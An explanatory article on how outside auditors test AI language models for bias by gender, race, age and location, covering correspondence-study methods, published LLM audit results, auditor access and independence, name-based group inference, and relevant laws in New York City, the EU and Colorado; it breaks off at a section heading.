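# Third-party auditing of AI model outputs for bias by gender, age and location

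## What a bias audit of an AI model is

A bias audit of an AI model tests whether the model's answers change with the gender, age, location or other characteristic of a person involved. The auditor sends the model many requests that are nearly identical except for that characteristic, records the answers and compares them between groups. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) defines an algorithmic audit as a measurement of a system's output against a normative standard, made by someone other than the system's maker. In a third-party audit, the auditor neither built the model nor deploys it, so an employer that checks the screening software it uses is not a third-party auditor.

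Most recent audits concern large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Such a model receives a prompt, which is a piece of text such as a question or a job advertisement followed by a résumé, and builds its answer one fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment and, in normal use, draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt might therefore produce a salary estimate of $60,000 on one run and $65,000 on the next, so an auditor learns very little from seeing one woman's estimate fall below one man's. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares distributions of answers rather than single answers.

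The groups that auditors compare usually come from discrimination law. A protected characteristic is an attribute on which a law restricts unequal treatment. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) starts from Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, sex, colour, religion and national origin. Title VII does not list age, which a separate US statute covers, or place of residence. But a postcode carries information about ethnicity and income, so it can act as a proxy, a variable that stands in for another.

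"Bias" has two meanings. In the statistical sense, it is a systematic difference between groups, one that remains on average over many cases. In the moral and legal sense, it is an unfair difference. A model that brings up breast screening more often with women than with men is biased in the first sense but hardly in the second. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) uses an old definition from Friedman and Nissenbaum that requires both, under which a biased computer system must "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Counting a model's answers can show that a difference is systematic, but showing that it is unfair takes an argument about how the groups ought to fare, which researchers often leave out. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found many that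 never explained which behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why.

### The correspondence study

Most audits of language models use a method much older than the models. Since the civil rights era, American researchers have sent pairs of trained testers, alike except for race or sex, to apply for jobs and housing. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan pointed out that training cannot make two people identical in an employer's eyes, and that testers who know the study's purpose may unintentionally produce the result they expect. They also noted that live testers are expensive, so samples are small and a few mismatched pairs can determine the result.

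In a correspondence study, the researcher sends out written applications from fictitious people instead of using testers, and varies one signal of who the applicants are. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from two job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and adapted Boston résumés for use in Chicago and vice versa. They used Massachusetts birth certificates from the 1970s to choose first names that were distinctively White or distinctively African-American. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names, such as Maurice and Jerome, when the answers did not match the birth records.

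Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly assigned an African-American name to one of each. They then recorded whether the employer called or e-mailed to invite the applicant to interview.

Of the 4,870 résumés, 9.65 per cent of those with White names received a call-back, compared with 6.45 per cent of those with African-American names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points means the call-back rate was about 50 per cent higher for White names, roughly the increase that eight extra years of experience would have brought. The names were assigned at random, so differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap. A better résumé raised the call-back rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for White applicants, but only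 from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black applicants. Addresses were also assigned at random, and living in a richer or Whiter neighbourhood raised the call-back rate, though no more for Black applicants than for White ones.

About 88 per cent of employers treated the White and Black applicants equally, nearly always by calling none of them back. Another 8.4 per cent favoured the White applicants, and 3.5 per cent favoured the Black applicants. Detecting such a difference takes thousands of applications. Bertrand and Mullainathan also acknowledged that call-backs do not show who was hired or at what wage, and that a name is only an indirect sign of race.

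A much larger successor, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies and found a racial gap of 2.1 points. The average gap between men and women was statistically insignificant, but the gaps varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An average over several language models can also hide biases that run in opposite directions.

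### From employers to language models

Bertrand and Mullainathan were limited mainly by the number of new job openings in the newspapers each week. An auditor can query a language model at any time through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends prompts and receives answers, and the fees are low. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which had models guess people's demographic group from their names, spent about $28 in all for two commercial models to classify roughly 40,000 names each. Résumés are longer than names and cost more to process, but Facchini still made 248,400 requests, and *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) planned for 1,490,400. An auditor can also submit one application under forty different names, a hundred times each, which would make any employer suspicious. If each request to the model opens a new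 conversation, the earlier submissions don't affect its answer.

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) did almost exactly this. They wrote prompts for five scenarios in which somebody asks a chatbot for advice about a named person: what to offer them for something they are selling, how likely they are to win a chess match, how likely they are to win an election, where they will rank among new professional athletes, and what starting salary to offer them. Most scenarios had several variations (the item for sale could be a bicycle, a car or a house, for instance), with fourteen in total. The researchers wrote each variation with three levels of detail, making 42 templates: almost no detail, a description in words, and the same description plus a relevant number, such as a price from a valuation guide. They filled each template with 40 names, ten each for Black women, White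 women, Black men and White men, and ran every combination 100 times. This produced 168,000 answers from a late-2023 version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They used names because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated a person's race. They also asked for only a number in reply, so nobody had to judge whether one answer was kinder than another.

The table gives the mean answers for three of the fourteen variations.

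| Request to GPT-4 | Detail in the prompt | Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer for a bicycle | almost none | $61 | $81 | $86 | $226 |
| | description | $336 | $332 | $340 | $351 |
| | description and number | $393 | $394 | $394 | $396 |
| Starting salary, lawyer | almost none | $79,375 | $79,785 | $83,950 | $82,485 |
| | description | $64,370 | $66,960 | $70,085 | $71,715 |
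| | description and number | $129,730 | $129,460 | $129,195 | $128,785 |
| Chance of winning a city council seat | almost none | 43% | 44% | 43% | 43% |
| | description | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| | description and number | 45% | 53% | 45% | 51% |

The most striking gap was for the bicycle, where GPT-4, given only a name, suggested offering a White man $226 and a Black woman $61. White women and Black men also received low offers, close to each other, so the gap reflects a large premium for White men more than a separate penalty for each other group. Salinas and colleagues then put all scenarios on a common scale except sport, which they had designed to bring out stereotypes in favour of Black athletes, and which did so in basketball. On that scale, names associated with Black women did worst overall. Individual results did not always follow this pattern. For example, when the prompt said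 nothing about experience, Black applicants for a software developer's job received slightly higher offers than White applicants.

Salinas and colleagues had expected a model to rely on stereotypes when it lacked better information, and the results with numerical anchors mostly fit this expectation. Once the prompt gave the bicycle's guide price of $500, the four offers were within three dollars of each other. Giving the lawyer's previous salary of $128,000 reversed the gap between White men and Black women and shrank it from more than $7,000 to less than $1,000. Verbal descriptions reduced gaps less reliably. Describing the house for sale widened the gap between White and Black sellers from almost nothing to about $27,000, and in some answers GPT-4 stated an assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. In the city council race, contrary to the expectation, the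 racial gap appeared only when the prompt included the numerical anchor, the $300,000 that the candidate had raised.

American law distinguishes two ways such differences can be unfair. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that never mentions the characteristic still burdens one group without a sound justification. Salinas and colleagues varied names rather than race itself, so they read their results as possible evidence of disparate impact, which would still depend on whether the gap can be justified. They imagine a model that gives more cautious investment advice to racial minorities. Some would defend the difference because race correlates with wealth and low-risk investments suit people with less money. Salinas and colleagues respond that such a policy should at least be chosen deliberately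 rather than result from a correlation the model picked up in training.

The audit is out of date as a description of current models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of résumés that were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name. The one model from 2023 favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names.

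### Users, subjects and two kinds of harm

In the bicycle prompt, the person with the name is the seller. The person typing remains anonymous, and actually loses money when the model suggests a generous offer. The seller is the subject, the person the answer is about; the buyer is the user, the person who asks. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness to users "first-person" and fairness to people under evaluation "third-person", and argue that the first deserves more attention than it gets, since people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. (They worked at OpenAI and tested OpenAI's models, so theirs was not a third-party audit.)

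Information about a user's group can reach the model in several ways. ChatGPT can store a user's name and draw on it in later conversations. Eloundou and colleagues examined a prompt asking for projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and found that how often ChatGPT chose each meaning varied with the name on the account. A user's wording alone can also suggest their group. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found that models answered factual questions with a more conservative slant when the phrasing suggested an older user. In some conversations, bias could affect both the user and the person they are asking about, as when one woman asks for help with a reference letter for another.

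The type of harm also varies. Harms of allocation arise when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. Harms of representation arise when a system shows a group in a less favourable light, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. A low salary offer is a harm of allocation. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives an example of a harm of representation, an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. Nobody loses a job through that search, but it can affect what people believe about who becomes a doctor. Measuring stereotypes does not measure lost jobs, but Blodgett and colleagues found researchers treating one as a stand-in for the other. Of the 146 papers they reviewed, 30 gave harms of allocation as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.

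### Four choices

Every audit needs a cue, a piece of text that indicates to the model which group a person belongs to. Salinas and colleagues used names. Other hiring audits listed by Keita and colleagues used a stated nationality or an award connected with a disability. Each of these cues also conveys other information. A name, for example, hints at social class.

The auditor then picks a reference group to measure the others against and decides what else about the two people being compared should be equal. Salinas and colleagues used White and male names as the reference group and kept the rest of each prompt identical. Keeping prompts identical is the usual practice, though it is not always the fairest comparison.

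The third choice is the measure. Salinas and colleagues suspected that an earlier audit of hiring had found no racial or gender bias partly because it recorded only yes-or-no answers, which may be too coarse to detect a modest difference. The kind of output matters as much as the scale. Keita and colleagues had five models assess male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimated salaries on average. The written recommendations used more words about warmth and fewer about agency for women, though this largely echoed descriptive words that the researchers had put into the two versions. The lists of recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men, so an audit of those lists alone would have found little difference.

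Finally, auditors choose whether to show the model one applicant or several, and whether to ask it to rate them, rank them or write about them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that none of their 36 planned contrasts between applicants' names was statistically significant after correction, while being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured.

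## Who audits, with what access and under which laws

Salinas and colleagues did not need permission to test GPT-4. They bought access like any other customer, wrote prompts about invented people and published their findings. But they could not see how people used the model in practice or whether any company acted on its answers. An auditor with access to an employer's hiring records can see both, but the employer pays for the audit.

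### Kinds of outside auditor

University researchers are independent if they can choose their question and publish unwelcome results without the developer's permission. A developer can weaken this independence without making any threat, by funding the research or by granting special access that it might later withdraw. Academics also have an incentive to report large gaps between groups, because papers that do so are usually easier to publish than papers that find none. Published audits may therefore overstate how often models treat groups differently.

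Journalists and campaigning groups often begin an audit in response to a complaint. They rarely have commercial ties to the developer, but a campaigning group may have taken a position before testing. If it publishes its prompts and the raw answers, sceptics can check the result, because rerunning a few thousand prompts costs little.

Unlike academics and journalists, regulators can compel a company to hand over records. They need to be independent of the companies they supervise and of the politicians who set their budgets. New York City's experience suggests that legal powers are of little use to an agency that waits for complaints.

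Audit firms see real records because their clients give them access. But the client also chooses the firm, agrees the scope of the work and decides whether to hire it again, so a firm that reports unfavorable results may lose the next contract. Rules can bar auditors who own shares in the client or helped build its software, but the firm still depends on the client for its fee.

Developers' reports on their own models are no substitute for outside testing. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, found that developers' reporting on bias was sparse and had declined over time, while outsiders covered bias more broadly and rigorously. But outsiders cannot fill every gap, because only the developer knows exactly what data went into training.

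### What each level of access can show

Most outside auditors use the API. They control every word they send and can repeat a prompt hundreds of times, so the API is the best form of access for showing that a cue caused a difference. Some interfaces also return the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, so an auditor can detect a slight lean towards one answer without drawing a hundred samples.

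An audit through the API tests the model without the product that a company builds around it, so it misses any bias that the product adds or removes. A vendor of screening software adds its own instructions, may delete names from résumés, and may turn the model's answer into a pass or fail result. A model that offers women less in a bare prompt might do no harm in a product that removes every sign of gender. The vendor's instructions could also create a gap that a bare prompt doesn't show, for example by telling the model to look for "cultural fit".

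An auditor checking a consumer chatbot for bias has to test the product itself, because it comes with hidden instructions from the developer and often with a memory of earlier conversations. For example, ChatGPT read "ECE" as early childhood education more often for some names than for others, and the name came from the user's account, not the question. To find such effects, an outsider must open accounts under different names, build up a history on each one and ask the same questions on all of them. This is slow, so the samples are usually much smaller than those from an API. The auditor also cannot switch off the product's parts one at a time. If two accounts receive different career advice, the cause could be the name, something in the stored history, or a trial that the developer is running on some users.

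Usage logs are records of real conversations or decisions. If women and men word their requests differently and get different answers as a result, the logs will contain that difference. An auditor who writes both prompts in a pair will miss it, because the auditor chooses the wording. OpenAI's researchers were able to use real chats in their study of ChatGPT, but outside auditors seldom can, mainly because the chats are private.

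The users in logs were not assigned to groups at random. The men and women differ in age, occupation and purpose, so a gap between the answers they receive may have nothing to do with how the model treats gender. Logs also leave out everyone who never applied for the job or who gave up on the chatbot after a bad first answer.

The deepest access is to the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine its output. An auditor who has them can keep one version indefinitely, trace how a name affects the calculation inside the model, and alter that calculation to see whether the answer changes. *Who Gets Counted?* ran a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on the researchers' own computer with fixed settings, and a second run on 2,000 names reproduced every label. But the companies behind the most popular chatbots keep the weights of their main models secret. Weights also don't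 include the instructions a vendor adds or show how people use the product, so access to them cannot replace the other kinds.

### Silent updates and terms of service

A developer can change the model behind an API or a chatbot without telling anyone. Gao and colleagues found that a gap in favour of White names in 2023 models disappeared or reversed in later ones, so a result for one version is poor evidence about the next. An update during an audit is worse, because it can look like bias. If an auditor submits all the women's résumés in March and all the men's in April, the effect of an update between the two can't be told apart from a gender gap. Submitting the résumés in random order avoids this. Auditors can also record the version name and date of each answer, and repeat a fixed set of prompts every few days to see whether the answers change.

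Terms of service are another obstacle. Developers commonly forbid automated use of their consumer products, false account details and attempts to get around safeguards. An audit of a chatbot's memory may need both automation and false account details. A researcher who breaks the terms might lose the account mid-audit or, at worst, face a lawsuit. The risk alone may lead a cautious university to refuse to approve the project.

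One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise that the developer will not sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues for this, borrowing the idea from computer security, where many companies invite outsiders to report flaws. The paper also proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and a shared channel for passing reports to every developer affected. A safe harbour would protect people who already have some access, but it would not give anyone access to the logs or the weights, and a voluntary promise depends on the developer's willingness to keep it.

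### Records without group labels

An auditor who invents applicants knows which group each one belongs to, but an auditor working from real records often has to infer it. Rejected applications usually include an address, which shows location, and sometimes a date of birth or graduation, which shows approximate age. They seldom state gender or ethnicity, so auditors often infer these from the applicant's name.

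In November 2026, *Who Gets Counted?* measured how much error comes from inferring people's race from their names. The main test used voters in North Carolina, where the electoral file includes self-reported race. The researchers gave the voters' names to three language models and several older tools, then compared the guesses with the file. Among nearly 18,000 voters who had reported that they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, correctly identified the race of 89.3 per cent of those it labelled.

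That figure is less impressive than it looks, because Haiku labelled only half of the voters and mostly refused or answered "Unknown" for the rest. An older tool, pyethnicity, labelled everybody and was right 78.5 per cent of the time. On the voters whom both tools labelled, pyethnicity scored 90.0 per cent and Haiku 89.3, so Haiku's lead came from skipping the hard names. Haiku gave no label to 75 per cent of Black voters and 67.5 per cent of White voters, compared with 18.2 per cent of Hispanic voters. It labelled far fewer people when the request included the voter's county, and it refused 99 per cent of names under one version of the request.

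Wrong labels tend to shrink the gap an auditor measures. Suppose a model recommends 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women for interview, and a fifth of the people in each labelled group belong to the other. The group labelled "men" then has a rate of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 per cent and the group labelled "women" a rate of 44 per cent, so a gap of 20 points looks like 12. This also happened with the voter file, where 20.4 per cent of White voters and 73.3 per cent of Black voters were registered Democrats. Estimates that used each tool's labels without correcting for errors understated this gap by between 36 and 65 per cent.

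Missing labels can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the difference was more than ten years when calculated from Haiku's labels. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were older than average, so leaving them out made Black voters as a group look younger than they were. When the researchers filled in the missing labels with pyethnicity's guesses, the error in the age gap almost vanished, but the error in the registration gap grew because the guesses added more wrong labels.

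A statistical method called BIRDiE did much better on registration. It uses the probability that a person belongs to each group instead of a single label, and it refines those probabilities using the outcome. Its main version missed the true registration gap by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points. However, it assumes that among people of the same race in the same area, the outcome is unrelated to the name. That may be reasonable for party registration, but it is doubtful for an AI model that reads names. A model that marks down distinctively Black names would treat Black applicants who have them worse than Black applicants who don't, so the assumption would fail for the kind of bias the auditor is looking for.

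Gender is easier to guess from names than race in some populations and nearly impossible to guess in others. In a mostly Western sample of political scientists, every tool was correct for at least 97 per cent of the people it labelled. The researchers also tested tools on 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters, deliberately including many that both men and women use. Haiku answered "Unknown" for 91.8 per cent of them. Genderize.io, a traditional tool, labelled 79.3 per cent, and its label matched the name's more common gender for 70.4 per cent of those. In a survey by Lockhart and colleagues that *Who Gets Counted?* cites, every tool tested misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents.

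The best way to learn people's gender or ethnicity is to ask them. An auditor who can't ask should at least check any guesses about gender or ethnicity against a sample of people who have stated their group, and report how many people received no label.

### The law in December 2026

Of the three laws below, only New York City's requires an outside audit for bias.

| Law | Gender | Age | Location | Who must test for bias |
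|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | yes | no | no | an independent auditor, every year |
| EU AI Act | yes, where EU law bans sex discrimination | yes, where EU law bans age discrimination | not in itself | developers of high-risk systems, from 2027 or 2028 |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | only through existing discrimination law | only through existing discrimination law | no | nobody |

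New York City's Local Law 144, which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces, applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has undergone a bias audit within the past year, the employer has published information about the audit, and candidates or employees have received notice. The auditor uses the impact ratio to compare how often the tool favours each group. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the law the first in the world to require such audits of commercial products, but points out that they cover only race and gender and only one type of bias, disparate impact. The law therefore does not require auditors to check whether a tool rejects older applicants.

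The employer or the vendor can hire the auditor. Under the city's rule, an auditor is not independent if it helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a financial interest in either. This excludes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the auditor still works for a paying client. The rule also requires the published summary to state how many people the calculation left out because their group was unknown. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool whose audit shows a wide gap, although the published figures could help someone sue under discrimination law.

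Few employers seem to have published audit reports. For *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked 391 employers and found reports from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only some tools. One condition listed in DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) is that the tool must substantially assist or replace human judgement. An employer can therefore decide that its software merely informs a recruiter and needs no audit. An outsider who finds no report on the employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

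The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper (2026) reports. DCWP relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their test calls never reached the agency. Even with a better hotline, complaints would be a poor way to find this kind of breach, because a rejected applicant rarely knows what software screened the application and cannot see how it treated anyone else.

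Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, note that DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), expects the agency's enforcement in general to become more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff than before.

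The EU AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring and assessing credit. The developers of these systems ("providers" in the Act) must look for and correct biases that are likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, including discrimination by sex and, at work, by age. EU law has no general ban on treating people differently because of where they live, though a rule based on postcodes may amount to indirect discrimination by ethnicity.

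These duties do not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets more organisations use especially sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. European data protection law restricts the use of such data, which makes it hard to check whether a system disadvantages an ethnic minority. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use it for this purpose in exceptional cases. A new Article 4a replaces that provision and extends it to providers of other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that deploy any of them ("deployers"). According to the preamble, deployers can cause bias too, and systems outside the high-risk group can also do harm,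 for example by blocking people from permits and public services. The extension does not oblige these organisations to test for bias.

Under Article 4a, a company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not do the job, so it must consider testing with invented applicants before it opens real files. It must limit who sees the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The most important condition for outside auditors is that the company may not let "other parties" receive or access the data. Article 4a names only providers and deployers, so it gives academics and journalists no right to see anything, and it leaves unclear whether a paid firm working inside the company's own systems counts as another party. An auditor could avoid the problem by writing the analysis and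 having the company run it and return only the totals, but would then have to trust the company to run it properly.

These restrictions mostly do not apply to audits of gender, age and location. The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists the sensitive categories: health, sex life and sexual orientation, race and ethnicity, religion and other beliefs, politics, union membership, genetic data, and biometric data that identify someone. Sex, age and home address are not among them, so the ordinary rules on personal data apply. However, an auditor testing whether postcodes act as a proxy for ethnicity needs data on ethnicity and is therefore subject to Article 4a.

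**Colorado.** In 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, which would have required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination by AI systems. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, two months before it was due to take effect (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI might delay that date (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

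The new act requires no bias audit and lists no protected groups. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public services. Companies must tell people that they use such a tool. If the decision is unfavourable, they must explain the tool's part in it within 30 days. They must also give the person a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. Anyone who believes the tool discriminated must rely on existing law, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, which covers sex and, in employment, age. The developer and deployer then each bear fault according to their share in the violation.

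The act's rules on versions are the most useful part for auditors. Developers must notify deployers of any update likely to change the tool's results in a way that matters for its intended use, and must keep version identifiers and change records for at least three years. A person who receives an unfavourable decision can ask for the tool's name and, if there is one, its version number. Outside researchers have no such right, but an applicant could pass these details on so that they know which version to test. General chatbots fall outside the act if nobody markets or configures them for these decisions and their terms forbid such use. An employer who consults one anyway, as in Salinas and colleagues' salary prompts, may still be liable for the result under discrimination law.

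## How an auditor signals which group a person belongs to

An auditor can signal a person's group to a model through an explicit statement, a first name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. Most audits use one of these cues and assume that another would lead to the same conclusion. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption and found that it often fails.

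The table shows one of their requests for medical advice in five forms. All four cues point to a Black user, and all except the dialect also point to a man. In each form, the user then asks whether to go to the doctor and asks for only a yes or no answer.

| Cue | What the model receives before the question |
|---|---|
| None | "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days." |
| Explicit statement | A stored note that the user is a Black male, then the same sentence |
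| First name | A stored note that the user's name is Tyrone, then the same sentence |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days." |
| Earlier conversation | A past exchange in which a Black man asked about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power, then the same sentence |

The stored notes imitate a chatbot's memory. The dialect is African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which many Black Americans speak and many do not.

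Auditors also have to keep out unplanned cues. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) wrote job, loan and hospital cases without pronouns, ages, places, or schools and employers that might hint at a person's group, so that a name was the only sign of gender or race. This is harder with real documents. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence from nine models that a résumé's prose can still reveal the applicant's group after identifying details are removed.

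### What a name carries besides gender

Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate thirty full names, such as Jamal Washington and Emily Walsh. The volunteers identified the intended race every time and the intended gender in 97.3 per cent of ratings. But they also rated Black names as lower in social class 56 per cent of the time, and never did so for White names. They took Hispanic names to belong to people born abroad in 95 per cent of ratings. On a five-point scale of familiarity, Black names averaged 3.01 and the others 3.95. If a model scores Jamal below Greg, it may be reacting to class or to an unfamiliar name. (The researchers recruited the volunteers themselves, so the exact percentages may not hold for the public.)

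Ease of pronunciation may also influence the results. Morla and colleagues expected the White names to be the easiest to say, but volunteers found the Black names easier and rated Geoffrey Schroeder the hardest. Names of White men had scored lowest in the hiring part of the audit, so difficulty of pronunciation could have contributed. When the researchers dropped the Schroeder names, three of the four significant results kept their direction, so pronunciation probably does not explain the whole pattern.

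To pick Black and White names that suggest the same social class, an auditor would need a class rating for each name. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) looked for such ratings in two well-known studies of how Americans perceive names. One study had measured only perceived race, and both had published their results for individual names as charts without the numbers.

Names can also signal traits that the auditor did not intend. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models write profiles of invented people. When the prompt gave a White name, each model described 72 to 82 per cent of the people as Jewish. When the prompt instead stated that the person was White, one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, described 84 per cent as Christian. One possible reason is that researchers often look for names that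 almost only White Americans have, and many of those are Hebrew. The lists that Tonneau and colleagues used include Shlomo, Mordechai and Tzipora.

A first name also suggests when a person was born. The same lists include Mamie and Ernestine as names for Black women, and Kinsleigh and Brynley as names for White women. An auditor who compared Ernestine with Kinsleigh would be comparing generations as well as races.

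Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate gender, age, popularity and race in 300,000 choices between two names. They gave small models, run on their own machines, a sentence with a gap and asked which name fitted best. They report six models in the abstract, but the choices came from five, at 60,000 each. They drew the names from the 500 most popular in the United States for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half of the rounds paired names of the same gender from different decades, and the other half paired names of different genders from the same decade.

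The order of the names had the largest effect. The odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second. The table gives the other effects, converted from the study's regression coefficients. A figure above 1 means the model favoured the kind of name in the left-hand column.

| Kind of name | Effect on the odds of choosing it, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Less typically male | 1.28 to 2.20 |
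| From the 1980s rather than the 2010s | 0.93 to 1.90 |
| More popular | 1.03 to 1.79 |
| More typical of White people | 0.94 to 1.21 |

All five models favoured female names, but two of them slightly disfavoured White names. The preference for older names is weak evidence of bias, because some of the sentences concerned a 45th birthday, a 20th high school reunion or a retirement plan, and a 1980s name fits these contexts.

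A name's popularity can affect a system's output, which could distort audits of race because raters find distinctively Black names less familiar. However, *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) found no significant effect of name frequency in a search system. Swapping a man's name for a woman's shifted that system's results 1.21 times as much as swapping one name for another of the same gender.

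A model's preference for certain names in a fill-in-the-blank test is also weak evidence of how it would treat people with those names. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes this point about surnames. A model may link a surname to an elite university without favouring it in a later decision.

### The same requests with four kinds of cue

Tonneau and colleagues expanded questions written by Kearney and colleagues into 14,440 requests for advice about health, salaries and legal rights. They chose requests whose answers should not depend on race or gender. The salary requests, for example, already stated the job, city, degree and experience.

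The cues added to the requests were three lists of 200 first names, 23 explicit statements, and past conversations of American users from two collections. A language model also translated the requests into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and a native speaker checked every translated part. This produced 14.8 million prompts for two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2.

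For each request, the researchers measured how much adding a cue changed the answer. They then correlated the changes produced by two cues to see whether both affected the answers to the same requests in the same way. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two patterns matched perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists, same race | 0.99 |
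| Past conversations from different collections, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements, same race | 0.84 |
| Past conversations and other kinds of cue, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue, same race | 0.49 |
| All different kinds of cue, same race | 0.66 |
| Same kind of cue, Black and White users | 0.98 |

In the last two rows, changing the kind of cue altered the answers more than changing the user's race. A note with a Black name changed the answers in almost the same way as a note with a White name, so most of the change came from adding a name at all. An auditor should therefore compare a Black name with a White name, never with a prompt that has no name. An equivalent comparison was not possible in the dialect test, which compared AAVE with ordinary standard English, because standard English is not specifically White.

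Tonneau and colleagues tested for bias by comparing the share of yes answers, or the average salary, between groups under each cue. They did this for nine combinations of three tasks and three models. In eight of the nine, at least one cue produced higher results for Black users while another produced higher results for White users, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap. With OLMo 2, for instance, the recommended salaries for Black users ranged from 8 per cent below those for White users to 0.6 per cent above, depending on the cue. The direction of the gender difference also changed with the cue in eight of the nine combinations.

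Tonneau and colleagues also worked out how often an auditor using a single cue would get a different result from the majority of cues. This happened in 32.4 per cent of cases for race (23 of 71) and 22.6 per cent for gender (14 of 62). These counts include cases where the single cue showed no clear gap and the majority did, or the reverse, so it is too strong to describe them, as the researchers do, as audits that would misstate the direction of the difference.

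The majority may also be wrong. Three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were lists of names, which changed answers in nearly the same way, so the majority leans towards the result that names give. This may partly explain why dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations and names rarely did.

The gaps were also small, with every ratio between the groups lying between 0.92 and 1.08. An auditor checking these models for a gap of 20 per cent on these tasks would have found none, whichever cue they used. The choice of cue matters most when an audit reports which group a small difference favours.

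### Whether the model recognises the group

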